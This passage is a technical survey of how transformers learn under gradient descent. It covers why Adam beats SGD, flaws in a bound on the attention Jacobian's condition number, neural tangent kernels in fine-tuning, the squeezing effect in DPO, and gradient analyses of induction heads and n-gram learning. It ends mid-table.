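Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for all weights. If the query gradients are 13 times smaller than the value gradients, the query weights move 13 times less, and a learning rate high enough for them may be too high for the value weights. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, which removes such differences. Noci and colleagues suggest this is one reason Adam works better than SGD on transformers.

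They tested the idea on German-to-English translation, with six encoder and six decoder layers. They removed normalisation, scaled the additions to the stream by 1/√L, and then multiplied the attention scores by 8.5, a factor they had calculated from the two formulas to make the query and value gradients equally large. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches reference translations, and the results are averages over five runs:

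| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| SGD, post-norm | 31.36 |
| SGD, scaled additions, no normalisation | 32.79 |
| SGD, scaled additions, no normalisation, scores × 8.5 | 35.69 |
| Adam, post-norm | 35.39 |
| Adam, pre-norm | 35.10 |

The factor of 8.5 alone adds 2.9 points and brings SGD level with Adam. But the factor also sharpens the attention, so it changes more than the gradients. The SGD runs also had 250,000 updates and the Adam runs 100,000, so the table doesn't show that SGD learned as fast. A cleaner test would leave the model unchanged and give the query and key weights their own learning rate.

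Other explanations don't involve attention. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2020), in *Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, attribute the gap to gradient noise with occasional extreme values that disrupt SGD. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the gap remains when every step uses the full training set. This removes sampling noise, so the result counts against noise as the main cause. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues propose that the cause is rare words, which together make up much of any text and which gradient descent learns more slowly than Adam does. They reproduced the gap in image networks and even in linear models with similarly imbalanced data.

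Linear models have no query or key weights, so unequal gradients in attention can't be the whole explanation. Pre-norm models also start with less of this imbalance, yet people still train them with Adam or similar methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead emphasise that curvature differs between weight blocks. The two explanations overlap, since a block with a small Jacobian also tends to have low curvature. Given the translation result, unequal gradients probably contribute to the gap, at least in small post-norm models. Noci and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and expect other factors to matter during training.

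### The condition number of the attention Jacobian

The norm of a Jacobian says nothing about how unevenly it treats different directions, which is what the condition number κ measures. Saratchandran and Lucey bound κ for the Jacobian of a head with respect to W_Q, W_K and W_V:

```
κ(J) ≤ κ(X)³ · κ(Λ) · κ(W_V) · ( κ(W_Q) + κ(W_K) )  +  κ(X) · κ(A)
```

Λ is the derivative of the softmax. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* uses the same bound to argue for starting from weight matrices with κ = 1, the lowest possible value.

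As written, the bound places no limit on κ(J), because κ(Λ) is always infinite. Each row of Λ sums to zero, so Λ sends a vector of ones to zero, and its smallest singular value is therefore zero. In the one-number head, for example, the singular values of Λ are 0.090 and 0. Lowering κ(W_Q) doesn't make the bound finite.

Both papers define κ only for matrices of full rank and assume that J has full rank, but the proof also applies κ to Λ, which never has full rank. Both also plot a finite value for the bound without explaining how they treat Λ's zero singular value. The software may have left it out, or rounding error may have turned it into a tiny positive number, in which case the plotted bound has little meaning. Saratchandran and Lucey infer that J has full rank from its finite measured condition number, but rounding could also produce a finite number for a matrix without full rank.

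Leaving out the zero does not repair the proof. It relies on the rule κ(CD) ≤ κ(C) κ(D), which holds for invertible square matrices but can fail for rectangular ones, even if both matrices and their product have full rank:

```
C = | 1  0  0 |     D = | 1  0     |     CD = | 1  0   |
    | 0  1  0 |         | 0  0.1   |          | 0  0.1 |
                        | 0  0.995 |
```

C and D each have a condition number of 1 (up to rounding), but their product has a condition number of 10. Most factors in the attention Jacobian are rectangular.

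The proof also stacks the three blocks on top of one another, but the derivative of the output with respect to all the weights has them side by side, because the effects of changing W_Q, W_K and W_V add up. The stacked matrix applies the same change to all three and lists the effects separately, so it generally has different singular values.

The one-number head is a counterexample, so these gaps in the proof cannot be fixed. Each of its weight matrices is a single number, so κ(W_Q), κ(W_K) and κ(W_V) are all 1. On the sequence 1, 3 with a causal mask, the Jacobian with respect to w_q, w_k and w_v has a condition number of 16 when w_q = 0.5 and about 60,000 when w_q = 2. At w_q = 2, attention has saturated and the query and key derivatives have almost vanished, but the condition numbers of the weights are still 1.

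### The two methods and their results

Saratchandran and Lucey add a fixed matrix to W_Q, W_K and W_V, with 10 on the main diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They state that adding λ to the diagonal lowers the condition number κ if λ meets a certain requirement, but their proof uses the smallest singular value where it should use the largest. For example, λ = 2 meets their requirement for a diagonal matrix with entries −1.9 and 0.1, yet adding it raises κ from 19 to 21. The corrected statement requires λ to be well above the largest singular value, which may well be true of λ = 10 in practice.

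*Conditioned Initialization for Attention* sets only the initial values of W_Q, W_K and W_V, which training can then change freely. W_Q and W_K start as random matrices with orthonormal columns, and W_V starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Both methods improved accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, for all five image transformers tested:

| Model | Default | With fixed matrix | Default | Conditioned initialisation |
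|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 80.7 ± 0.41 | 81.7 ± 0.38 | 80.3 | 81.5 |
| DeiT-B | 81.6 ± 0.30 | 82.6 ± 0.32 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 ± 0.28 | 84.1 ± 0.25 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| XCiT-M | 82.6 ± 0.39 | 83.5 ± 0.35 | 82.6 | 83.5 |
| DaViT-B | 84.3 ± 0.26 | 84.9 ± 0.21 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

The first pair of columns gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds. For ViT-B the gain is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The second pair has no standard deviations, although the gains are similar in size. With conditioned initialisation, the image models needed 20–30% fewer epochs to reach the final accuracy of the default initialisation.

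The gains extend to text. Average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.6 to 79.4 with the fixed matrix and to 79.6 with conditioned initialisation. In a GPT-2 model with 472 million weights, conditioned initialisation lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 44.2 to 42.7 (lower is better). On small image datasets, mimetic initialisation, an older method that imitates patterns in trained weights, also achieves most of the gain. For a small model trained on pet photographs, accuracy was 26.7% with the default initialisation and 47.7% with either mimetic or conditioned initialisation.

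Better conditioning may still be the reason for the gains, since the measured condition number of the Jacobian fell in both papers, but both methods also change the size of the weights. A random 768-by-64 matrix, the shape of W_Q in one head of ViT-B, already has a condition number of about 1.8, so lowering it to 1 at the start gains little. However, the new W_Q and W_K are 1.8 times larger than random weights with standard deviation 0.02, which makes the attention scores more than three times larger. According to the formula of Noci and colleagues, the larger weights also make the query and key derivatives about three times larger relative to the value derivative. The same kind of rebalancing helped SGD in the translation experiment.

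Conditioned initialisation also gives every head the same W_V, which copies the first 64 of the 768 entries in each token's vector. Each head's value matrix is perfectly conditioned, but the 12 matrices together have rank 64, so at the start of training a layer's heads can pass on only those 64 entries.

The fixed matrix changes the scale far more. In ViT-B, it adds the same 64 token entries, multiplied by ten, to both the query and the key. If normalised entries have a typical size of 1, a token's score with itself is about 10 × 10 × 64 / √64 = 800, while its scores with unrelated tokens are typically within about 100 of zero. Each token would attend almost only to itself at the start of training, so its covariance would be close to zero and the query and key derivatives would nearly vanish. If models train better from this start, well-balanced query and key derivatives can't be the reason.

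Some other results fit the conditioning theory better. A slower version of the fixed-matrix method, which computes the singular values and keeps each weight matrix's condition number below 2, reached 82.0 on ViT-B instead of 81.7. But it also enlarges the weights, doubling their largest singular value. Neither paper compares its method with random weights of the same size as the modified ones, or with perfectly conditioned weights at the default size. Those two controls would show how much of the gain comes from conditioning and how much from scale.

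## How an update on one input changes outputs on others

All inputs share the same weights, so a gradient step on one training example also changes the outputs on other inputs.

### The kernel from one gradient step

Write J(x) for the parameter Jacobian at input x, and g for the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs on a training input x_u. The loss gradient is J(x_u)ᵀ g, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η J(x_u)ᵀ g. Multiplying by the Jacobian at another input x_o gives the change in the output there:

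```
change in output at x_o  ≈  −η · K(x_o, x_u) · g

K(x_o, x_u) = J(x_o) J(x_u)ᵀ
```

K is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). For a network with one output it is a number, and for a language model it is a matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary token. If K is zero, the step has no first-order effect at x_o. (Lin looks for learned features in this kernel's eigenvectors, and influence functions combine the same gradients with curvature to estimate the effect of removing a training example.)

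An inner product over all the weights is a sum of inner products over the separate weight blocks. The closed forms for attention therefore give one term per block. With W_O merged into W_V, unprimed symbols for position i of x_o, primed ones for position j of x_u, and q for a query:

```
value block:   (m_i · m′_j) I
query block:   (x_i · x′_j) W_Vᵀ C_i W_K W_Kᵀ C′_j W_V / d_k
key block:     (q_i · q′_j) W_Vᵀ C_i C′_j W_V / d_k
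```

An update on one input changes the output on another through the value weights when the two inputs' attention-weighted means have a nonzero inner product. For the update to have an effect through the query or key weights, each input must also have a nonzero covariance.

Take the one-number head with w_o fixed at 1, and read it at the second token. Sequence A is 1, 3 and sequence B is 3, 3:

| Pair | Query weight | Key weight | Value weight | Kernel |
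|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.294 | 0.073 | 8.440 | 8.807 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 8.715 | 8.715 |
| B and B | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The kernel between A and B is about 8.72. All of it comes from the value weight, because B's tokens are identical, which makes its query and key derivatives zero. Suppose the target for B is 2 and the loss is half the squared error. B's output is 3, so the error is 1, and a gradient step with learning rate 0.01 lowers w_v from 1 to 0.97. A's output falls by 0.01 × 8.715 ≈ 0.087, to 2.818, while its attention weights stay at 0.047 and 0.953. The prediction is exact because the step changes only w_v and the output is linear in w_v.

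### The lazy regime

Each training step changes the weights and, in general, the Jacobians and the kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that the kernel stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite network width, if the weights start as suitably scaled Gaussian random numbers and training uses gradient descent with a very small learning rate. Each weight then moves so little that the parameter Jacobian hardly changes, but there are so many weights that the outputs can still fit the data. Training in this lazy regime is equivalent to kernel regression, in which the learned change in the output at a new input is a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and the training inputs.

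Ordinary pretraining does not meet these conditions, because real networks have finite width and usually train with Adam at learning rates that move the weights a long way. A constant Jacobian would also rule out much of what pretraining achieves, such as the induction heads that Hoogland and colleagues saw emerge during training. The Jacobian's value block is AX ⊗ I, so it changes when a head learns a new attention pattern. In the one-number head, raising w_q from 0.5 to 1 lowers the query weight's contribution to the kernel of input A with itself from 0.294 to 0.0009.

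Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, is more likely to be in the lazy regime because it changes the weights less. But it starts from trained weights, so the 2018 theorem doesn't cover it either.

### Does fine-tuning stay lazy?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced the random start with the assumption that the task is close enough to pretraining for an infinitely wide pretrained model to solve it without fine-tuning. Then g goes to zero as the width grows, and the weights need only a small adjustment. Under this assumption and some technical conditions on the network, they proved that fine-tuning is lazy.

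The assumption is more plausible when the task is posed as a prompt. For example, to classify a film review, one can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The usual alternative is to add a new classifier with random weights on top of the model. This breaks the assumption because the classifier's initial errors stay large at any width.

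They also derived a kernel for Adam. Early in training, Adam roughly uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the kernel becomes the inner product of J(x_o) with the signs of J(x_u), which is not symmetric in the two inputs. Littwin and Yang found in 2023 that no kernel describes Adam in some settings, such as late in training with large batches.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanks, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with kernel regression, which never updates the network. With SGD and 64 examples per class, accuracy on four of the tasks was:

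| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The paper reports that the kernel reached at least 90% of fine-tuned performance on 12 tasks, and that fine-tuning looked lazy on 8 of those. Without a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt. On TREC, the worst case in the table, the prompt was only a colon.

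However, the tests for laziness were lenient. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by an average relative distance of less than 2, which allows them to more than double. Malladi and colleagues set these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The results support a linear approximation for some tasks but don't show that the kernel stayed fixed.

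If fine-tuning is lazy, the kernel also explains why LoRA works. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a low-rank addition BA, where B starts random and A starts at zero. The initial gradient for A is Bᵀ times the gradient for W. If the rank is high enough, this random projection approximately preserves inner products between gradients, so LoRA starts with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

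Work on larger language models has mostly weakened the claim that the kernel stays constant. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel's size changes during fine-tuning while its direction, measured by cosine similarity with the initial kernel, stays stable. A stable direction may be enough for the paper's purpose, which is to choose training data using the initial kernel, but it is weak evidence about mechanisms. In the one-number head, raising w_q from 0.5 to 2 almost eliminates A's query and key derivatives, yet the kernel matrix for A and B keeps a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original because most of the kernel comes from the value weight.

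*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear behaviour does not always appear, and adds a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights to produce it. Its theory therefore describes this modified procedure better than ordinary fine-tuning. *LARK* (2026), which selects reasoning examples for training smaller models, assumes lazy training in its proof, whereas *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) supplements its kernel theory by testing whether training is lazy in LLaMA-3-8B.

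### From outputs to probabilities

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, need less than a constant kernel. They decompose the effect of one step on the log-probabilities at x_o into three factors:

```
change in log-probabilities at x_o
   ≈  −η · (I − 1 p_oᵀ) · K(x_o, x_u) · (p_u − e_y)
```

Here p_o and p_u are the model's predicted probabilities at the two inputs, and e_y has a 1 at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The factor on the right is the prediction error, which the kernel converts into a change in logits at x_o. The factor on the left subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes from each logit change, as the softmax derivative does for attention scores.

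In the earlier example, three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. If K is the identity matrix and η = 0.1, a step on the same input changes the logits by −0.07, +0.08 and −0.01. The average change, weighted by probability, is −0.034, so to first order the log-probabilities change by −0.036, +0.114 and +0.024. The third token gains probability although its logit falls, because the logit falls by less than the average.

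For whole responses, x_u includes the prompt and the response up to the current token, and the effects of all the training tokens add up. The decomposition still holds for each token because the earlier tokens come from the dataset during training rather than from the model's own output.

To explain many training steps at once, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. They checked this directly on handwritten digits. The kernel's size changed considerably over 1,000 epochs, but the ranking of which digits most affected each other was fairly stable after the early epochs. For example, 4 and 9 strongly affected each other.

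Calculating the kernel for language models required too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on it, the squared change in log-probabilities divided by the squared sizes of the other two factors. A stable lower bound doesn't guarantee a stable kernel. They also expect the kernel between a normal response and a scrambled one to be very small, but the lower bound for this pair was large, especially late in fine-tuning. They attribute this to a strong downward influence, which means the kernel's size alone is not a good measure of similarity.

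### What happens to responses outside the training set

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples from two preference datasets. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. During training, they regularly measured the log-probabilities of the chosen response and many alternatives for 500 of the prompts.

In one run of supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the chosen responses, the average log-probability of those responses rose from −130 to −90. Rejected responses and rephrasings of the chosen ones first became slightly more likely and then less likely. This happened because the kernel initially raises the probability of texts similar to the chosen response. As the prediction error shrinks, this effect weakens, and the need for probabilities to sum to one outweighs it. Randomly ordered words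 became less likely from the start.

As training went on, the chosen response to one prompt kept becoming more likely even when it followed a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause a kind of hallucination in which the model answers one question with material from another. The measurement is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. A log-probability of −90 for the whole text is a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so an increase doesn't mean that the model would produce that answer.

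### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both responses, raising the log-probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. Each update is a supervised step towards the chosen response minus one towards the rejected response, and both steps shrink as the model learns to separate the two. Several groups had noticed that the chosen response often becomes less likely along with the rejected one. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, nearly every response they tracked became less likely, which raises the question of where the probability went.

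Their answer starts with a single softmax and fixed features, where a step that pushes down one token changes the logits by η′(p − e_y), with the kernel's size absorbed into η′. For four tokens and η′ = 1:

| Token | Before | After pushing down b | After pushing down d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.138 |
| c | 0.0999 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| d | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |

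Pushing down d frees almost no probability, because d had almost none. Yet b and c lose about a third of theirs, and all of it goes to a. Their logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so a's rises much faster. To first order, a token i other than the rejected token y gains probability only if

```
p_i + p_y  >  Σ_j p_j²
```

When all tokens are equally likely, every token except the rejected one gains probability. When one token dominates, usually only that token gains, and a smaller probability p_y for the rejected token makes it harder for the others to gain. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains.

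The effect should be strongest in off-policy DPO, where people or other models wrote the responses, because the model being trained often assigns such text low probability. In one such experiment, the log-probability of the model's most likely next token, summed over the positions in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 within 8 epochs. This was faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses rose during supervised fine-tuning. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which makes the predictions more concentrated, also made the log-probabilities of the other responses fall faster.

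As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland included the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. They compared Qwen1.5-1.8B trained this way with the standard method on about 1,000 test questions, using two language models as judges. The table gives the share of comparisons that the modified method won:

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
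|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model was worse before DPO and better after it, as predicted. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the judges disagree by up to 14 points and 51.5% could differ from an even result by chance. Adding the rejected responses also doubles the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the experiment did not control for this.

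### Other reasons why chosen responses become less likely

A chosen response can also lose probability without any squeezing, if its kernel with the rejected response is large. Suppose we train the one-number head to raise its output on the sequence 2, 2 relative to its output on 3, 3. The outputs are 2w_v and 3w_v, so training must lower w_v, which reduces both outputs but reduces the second more. Ren and Sutherland considered this effect too weak to make nearly all responses fall so quickly. The rising probability of the top choices supports their view, though both mechanisms may well operate together.

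The squeezing proof also covers only the push against the rejected response. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same, and subtracting the two errors cancels p:

```
(p − e_chosen) − (p − e_rejected)  =  e_rejected − e_chosen
```

Only two logits change, so the probabilities of all the other tokens change by the same fraction. Squeezing can therefore arise only from later tokens, where the contexts have diverged. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

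*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same effect in vision-language models and attributes it to rejected answers that already have low probability under the model, rather than to an inherent flaw of preference training. The loss on these answers is small, but DPO often fails to reduce their gradient enough, so the paper proposes controlling that gradient.

Other work extends Ren and Sutherland's decomposition to reinforcement learning. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, applies it to GRPO, a method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Ren uses influence scores to identify tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalise, and reports average gains on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the empirical kernel to study reinforcement learning.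 *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the decomposition to study why models refuse harmless requests, but analyses only the first token of the response.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on a stronger stability assumption, that the relative influence between examples is similar during and after pretraining. Ren and Sutherland's language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they don't provide evidence for this assumption. The paper also proves a symmetry property of one-step influence. The kernel is symmetric for plain gradient descent, but two examples' effects on each other need not be equal. In the one-number head, a step on B towards the target 2 lowers A's output by 0.087, while the same kind of step on A lowers B's by 0.079, because A's initial error is smaller.

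### The training Jacobian

The kernel tracks how a step on one input affects the output on another. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, instead study how the weights at the end of training depend on the weights at the start. Their training Jacobian is the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, a square matrix with one row and one column per weight. For plain gradient descent, it is a product with one factor per step:

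```
(I − η H_T) ⋯ (I − η H_2)(I − η H_1)
```

where H_t is the Hessian of the loss at step t. In the first example, y = Wx with x = (4, 5), the Hessian is constant. Each row of W has curvature 41 along x and zero curvature perpendicular to it. With η = 0.01, a step multiplies an initial difference along x by 0.59, so after ten steps only 0.5% of it remains. A difference perpendicular to x lies along a null direction and never changes.

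Belrose and Scherlis computed the full matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial weights, for a network with 4,810 weights trained on small images of digits. About 3,000 of the matrix's singular values were extremely close to one, and training left differences in the initial weights along these directions almost unchanged. Training amplified differences along roughly 500 other directions and shrank them along about 750, with no sharp boundaries between the groups.

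The directions that training leaves unchanged had almost no effect on predictions for test images, but they did affect predictions for white noise. They were similar across random seeds and even after shuffling the labels, and they mostly disappeared when the training images were white noise. They therefore depend mainly on the input data, like the data-dependent null directions of the parameter Jacobian. Belrose and Scherlis found that, on test images, the parameter Jacobian at random initial weights had about 600 singular values near zero, and that the corresponding directions overlapped strongly with those that training left unchanged. But there were about 3,000 unchanged directions, so most of them were not null at the start, and the initial parameter Jacobian alone cannot account for them.

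## What gradient formulas show about how attention learns a task

The tangent kernel changes as attention learns a task, so researchers study this process using a simple transformer and a simple task. This lets them write a closed-form formula for the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight block, averaged over all possible training sequences. They start with weights at or near zero, calculate what a gradient step stores in one block, substitute the result into the formula for another block, and repeat.

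### A task that needs an induction head

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, applied this method to the induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In their task, most characters follow one another with the same frequencies as in a sample of Shakespeare. The exceptions are a few "trigger" characters. Each sequence pairs every trigger with a random output character, which always follows it in that sequence. If "a" is a trigger, for example, every "a" might come before a "q" in one sequence and before a "k" in the next. A model can memorise the Shakespeare frequencies, but it can learn the pairings only from the sequence itself. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the output characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached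 about 55%.

For the analysis, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model to one head per layer. They fixed W_Q to the identity, so each layer has a single merged query-key matrix B, and the score of token i for token j is x_iᵀ B x_j. They trained only B_1 and B_2 (for the two layers), the second layer's W_O and a linear feed-forward layer, and left everything else at its random initial values. An induction head then needs three things:

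- B_1 makes each position attend to the one before it, so every position receives a copy of the preceding token.
- B_2 matches the current token with these copies, so the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.
- W_O turns that token's value vector into a prediction of the same token.

Each of these is a list of associations between pairs of vectors, and a matrix can store such a list as a sum of outer products:

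```
W = Σ α_ab s_a t_bᵀ        s_aᵀ W t_b ≈ α_ab
```

The formula on the right holds if the vectors s_a have length one and are nearly orthogonal to each other, and the same is true of the t_b. Random vectors come close to this in high dimensions. At the width of 128 used in the experiments, their inner products are typically about 0.09 in magnitude. A loss gradient is also a sum of outer products, so gradient descent stores such associations without any special mechanism.

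### Three gradient steps

The theory uses an even simpler task, with one trigger and N equally likely tokens. Each sequence has length T and ends at the trigger's second occurrence, where the model has to predict the output token that followed the first.

The first step trains W_O. Attention is still uniform, so the input to W_O is z, the average value vector of the sequence. Starting from zero, one step with learning rate η gives

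```
W_O = (η/N) Σ_k (z̄_k − z̄) u_kᵀ
```

where u_k is the unembedding vector of token k, z̄ is the mean of z over all sequences, and z̄_k is its mean over sequences whose correct answer is k. If k is the answer, k must have appeared after the first trigger, while the other tokens are no more common than usual. The difference z̄_k − z̄ is therefore mostly k's own value vector divided by T, and W_O learns to turn each token's value vector into a prediction of that token. The position vectors cancel because they don't depend on the answer. The model's predictions are still almost random, since the head averages over the whole sequence and can't tell the answer from any other token in it.

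The second step trains B_2, whose gradient contains the covariance from the derivative of the softmax:

```
B_2 = η · E[ x_T · (1/T) Σ_t r_t (x_t − x̄)ᵀ ]
```

Here r_t measures how much attending to token t would lower the loss. Because of the first step, r_t is largest where token t is the answer, so B_2 learns to match the current token with whatever is unusual about the key at that position. The keys come from the first layer, which so far averages all tokens up to each position. With T = 256 and the answer at position 128, the trigger makes up 1/128 of the average at that position, compared with a mean of about 1/360 over all positions. This small surplus is enough for B_2 to associate the trigger with its own copy.

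The third step trains B_1. The head now attends more to the answer if the key at the answer's position contains more of the trigger. The gradient therefore shifts the first layer's attention at that position towards the trigger, which is always one position earlier. Because the answer's position varies between sequences, averaging the gradient over sequences associates every position with the one before it. The association is weaker for later positions, partly because of a factor of 1/t. In the experiments, B_1 also learned early positions much faster than late ones.

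For the second step, the proof bounds the unwanted associations by a multiple of T/N, where T is the sequence length and N is the vocabulary size. The wanted association is of order 1/T, so the proof needs N to be much larger than T². The experiments succeeded with a vocabulary of 65 characters and sequences of length 256, for which T² is 65,536, so the theorem doesn't explain their success. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and expect a finer argument to improve it.

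### Why the blocks learn in this order

The one-number head shows why. With w_q and w_v fixed at 1 and w_k starting at 0, the second token in the sequence 1, 3 attends equally to both tokens. The derivative of the output with respect to w_o is their mean, 2. The derivative with respect to w_k is w_o × C × 3 = 3w_o, which is zero until w_o moves away from zero. Similarly, the gradient for B_2 has W_O as a factor, and the gradient for B_1 has both W_O and B_2.

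If W_O is random instead of zero, the query-key gradients are nonzero but carry no useful information about where to attend. Bietti and colleagues tested this by freezing different blocks for the first 300 training steps. The query-key matrices learned nothing useful while W_O was frozen, but W_O learned the right associations on its own. B_2 was also easier to learn with B_1 frozen than B_1 was with B_2 frozen, although training both together seemed to help.

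### How a gradient identifies the relevant token

In Bietti's task, the token that matters is always the previous one. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies a task in which a hidden graph gives each position at most one "parent", an earlier position on which its token depends. The graph is the same for all sequences, but each sequence has its own table π of transition probabilities. The model must learn the graph during training and estimate π from each sequence.

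Let a_i be the first layer's attention at position i. Up to an error that shrinks for long sequences, the gradient step for its scores is proportional to

```
β_0 · ( diag(a_i) − a_i a_iᵀ ) · g_i

g_ij = E[ π(s_i | s_j) / μ(s_i) ] − 1
```

The matrix in brackets is the softmax derivative, and s_i is the token at position i. The ratio compares the probability of s_i if s_j were its parent with its overall probability, μ(s_i). When s_j is the true parent, g_ij equals the χ²-mutual information, a measure of how strongly two tokens depend on each other. Nichani and colleagues prove that g_ij is largest for the parent, using the fact that information can only be lost along a chain of dependent tokens.

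For example, suppose there are two symbols and each token's parent is the previous token. In half of the sequences, a token repeats its parent with probability 0.9, and in the other half it differs from its parent with the same probability. Both symbols are equally common overall, so the ratio for the parent is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 with probability 0.1, which gives g = 0.64. For the token two positions back, the two kinds of sequence contribute +0.512 and −0.512, which cancel, so g is 0. For the token three positions back, g is 0.41. The parent's score therefore grows fastest, and its attention weight eventually differs from 1 by at most a multiple of 1/T.

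Here the first layer learns before the second, the opposite of the order in Bietti's analysis. The two results are consistent because Nichani and colleagues fix W_O at its correct value and start B_2 as β_0 times the identity, which already weakly matches each token with itself. The first layer's gradient is proportional to β_0, so with β_0 = 0 it would learn nothing. Their result explains how attention finds the right token once the later blocks can use it, but not how those blocks learn to use it.

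### Plateaus at shorter n-grams

When a task depends on several earlier tokens, training often stalls at intermediate solutions. In an n-gram task, the next token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, again with new probabilities for each sequence. A transformer can solve it by finding earlier occurrences of the same n − 1 tokens and counting which tokens followed. A simpler solution, the k-gram estimator, compares only the last k − 1 tokens.

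*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* proves that these shorter solutions are near-stationary points, where the loss gradient almost vanishes. The proof starts from a general formula for the derivative of the loss with respect to a single weight θ:

```
∂loss / ∂θ = E ⟨ p_model − p_true , ∂ log p_model / ∂θ ⟩
```

At a k-gram solution the model still makes errors, but they average to zero over sequences that share the last k − 1 tokens. The errors therefore cancel in the expectation if the second factor depends only on those tokens and the sequence's probability table. It does, because the heads that could fetch earlier tokens have zero value matrices and the second layer does not use their outputs. Changing only one of these conditions has no effect, just as changing only w_q or only w_k had no effect on the one-number head when both were zero.

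The gradient vanishes only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention scores. The paper states that the error from estimating frequencies decays exponentially with the sequence length T, but the mean squared error of an estimated frequency falls only as 1/T. The gradient still vanishes in the limit, but more slowly than the paper implies.

The experiments are far from this limit. They used a simplified two-layer model trained on trigrams with five symbols and sequences of 32 tokens, in which a given pair of symbols occurs only once or twice on average. The plateaus still appeared as the first-layer heads changed what they attended to. Both heads began with uniform attention, then both attended to the previous token, and finally one switched to the token two back. For 4-grams, the plateaus in the loss matched the losses of the shorter estimators.

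These runs used Adam, which rescales small gradients, so a small gradient alone can't explain the pauses. They likely occur because, near a stationary point, the gradient of each small batch is mostly noise, so the rescaled steps largely cancel. The theory also doesn't cover how training leaves a plateau or how long it stays there.

### What changes with sign gradient descent

Sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, moves every weight by the same amount η and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this method for one attention head with separate query and key matrices, followed by a fixed linear layer. Each example has two tokens. One contains the signal, a vector with a single nonzero entry whose sign gives the correct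 class, and the other contains random noise spread over many entries.

The optimiser affects whether the model learns the signal or the noise first. Suppose the signal vector has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, and the noise vector has 100 nonzero entries of size 0.1, so both have length one. A sign step of size η that moves each relevant entry in the right direction changes a weight vector's inner product with the signal by η and with the noise by 10η. Under plain gradient descent, the signal has an advantage because all examples contribute to its gradient, while each noise vector belongs to a single example.

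Li and colleagues prove that training goes through four stages, and illustrate them in a run of 2,000 steps:

| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The value weights start to memorise the noise in the training examples |
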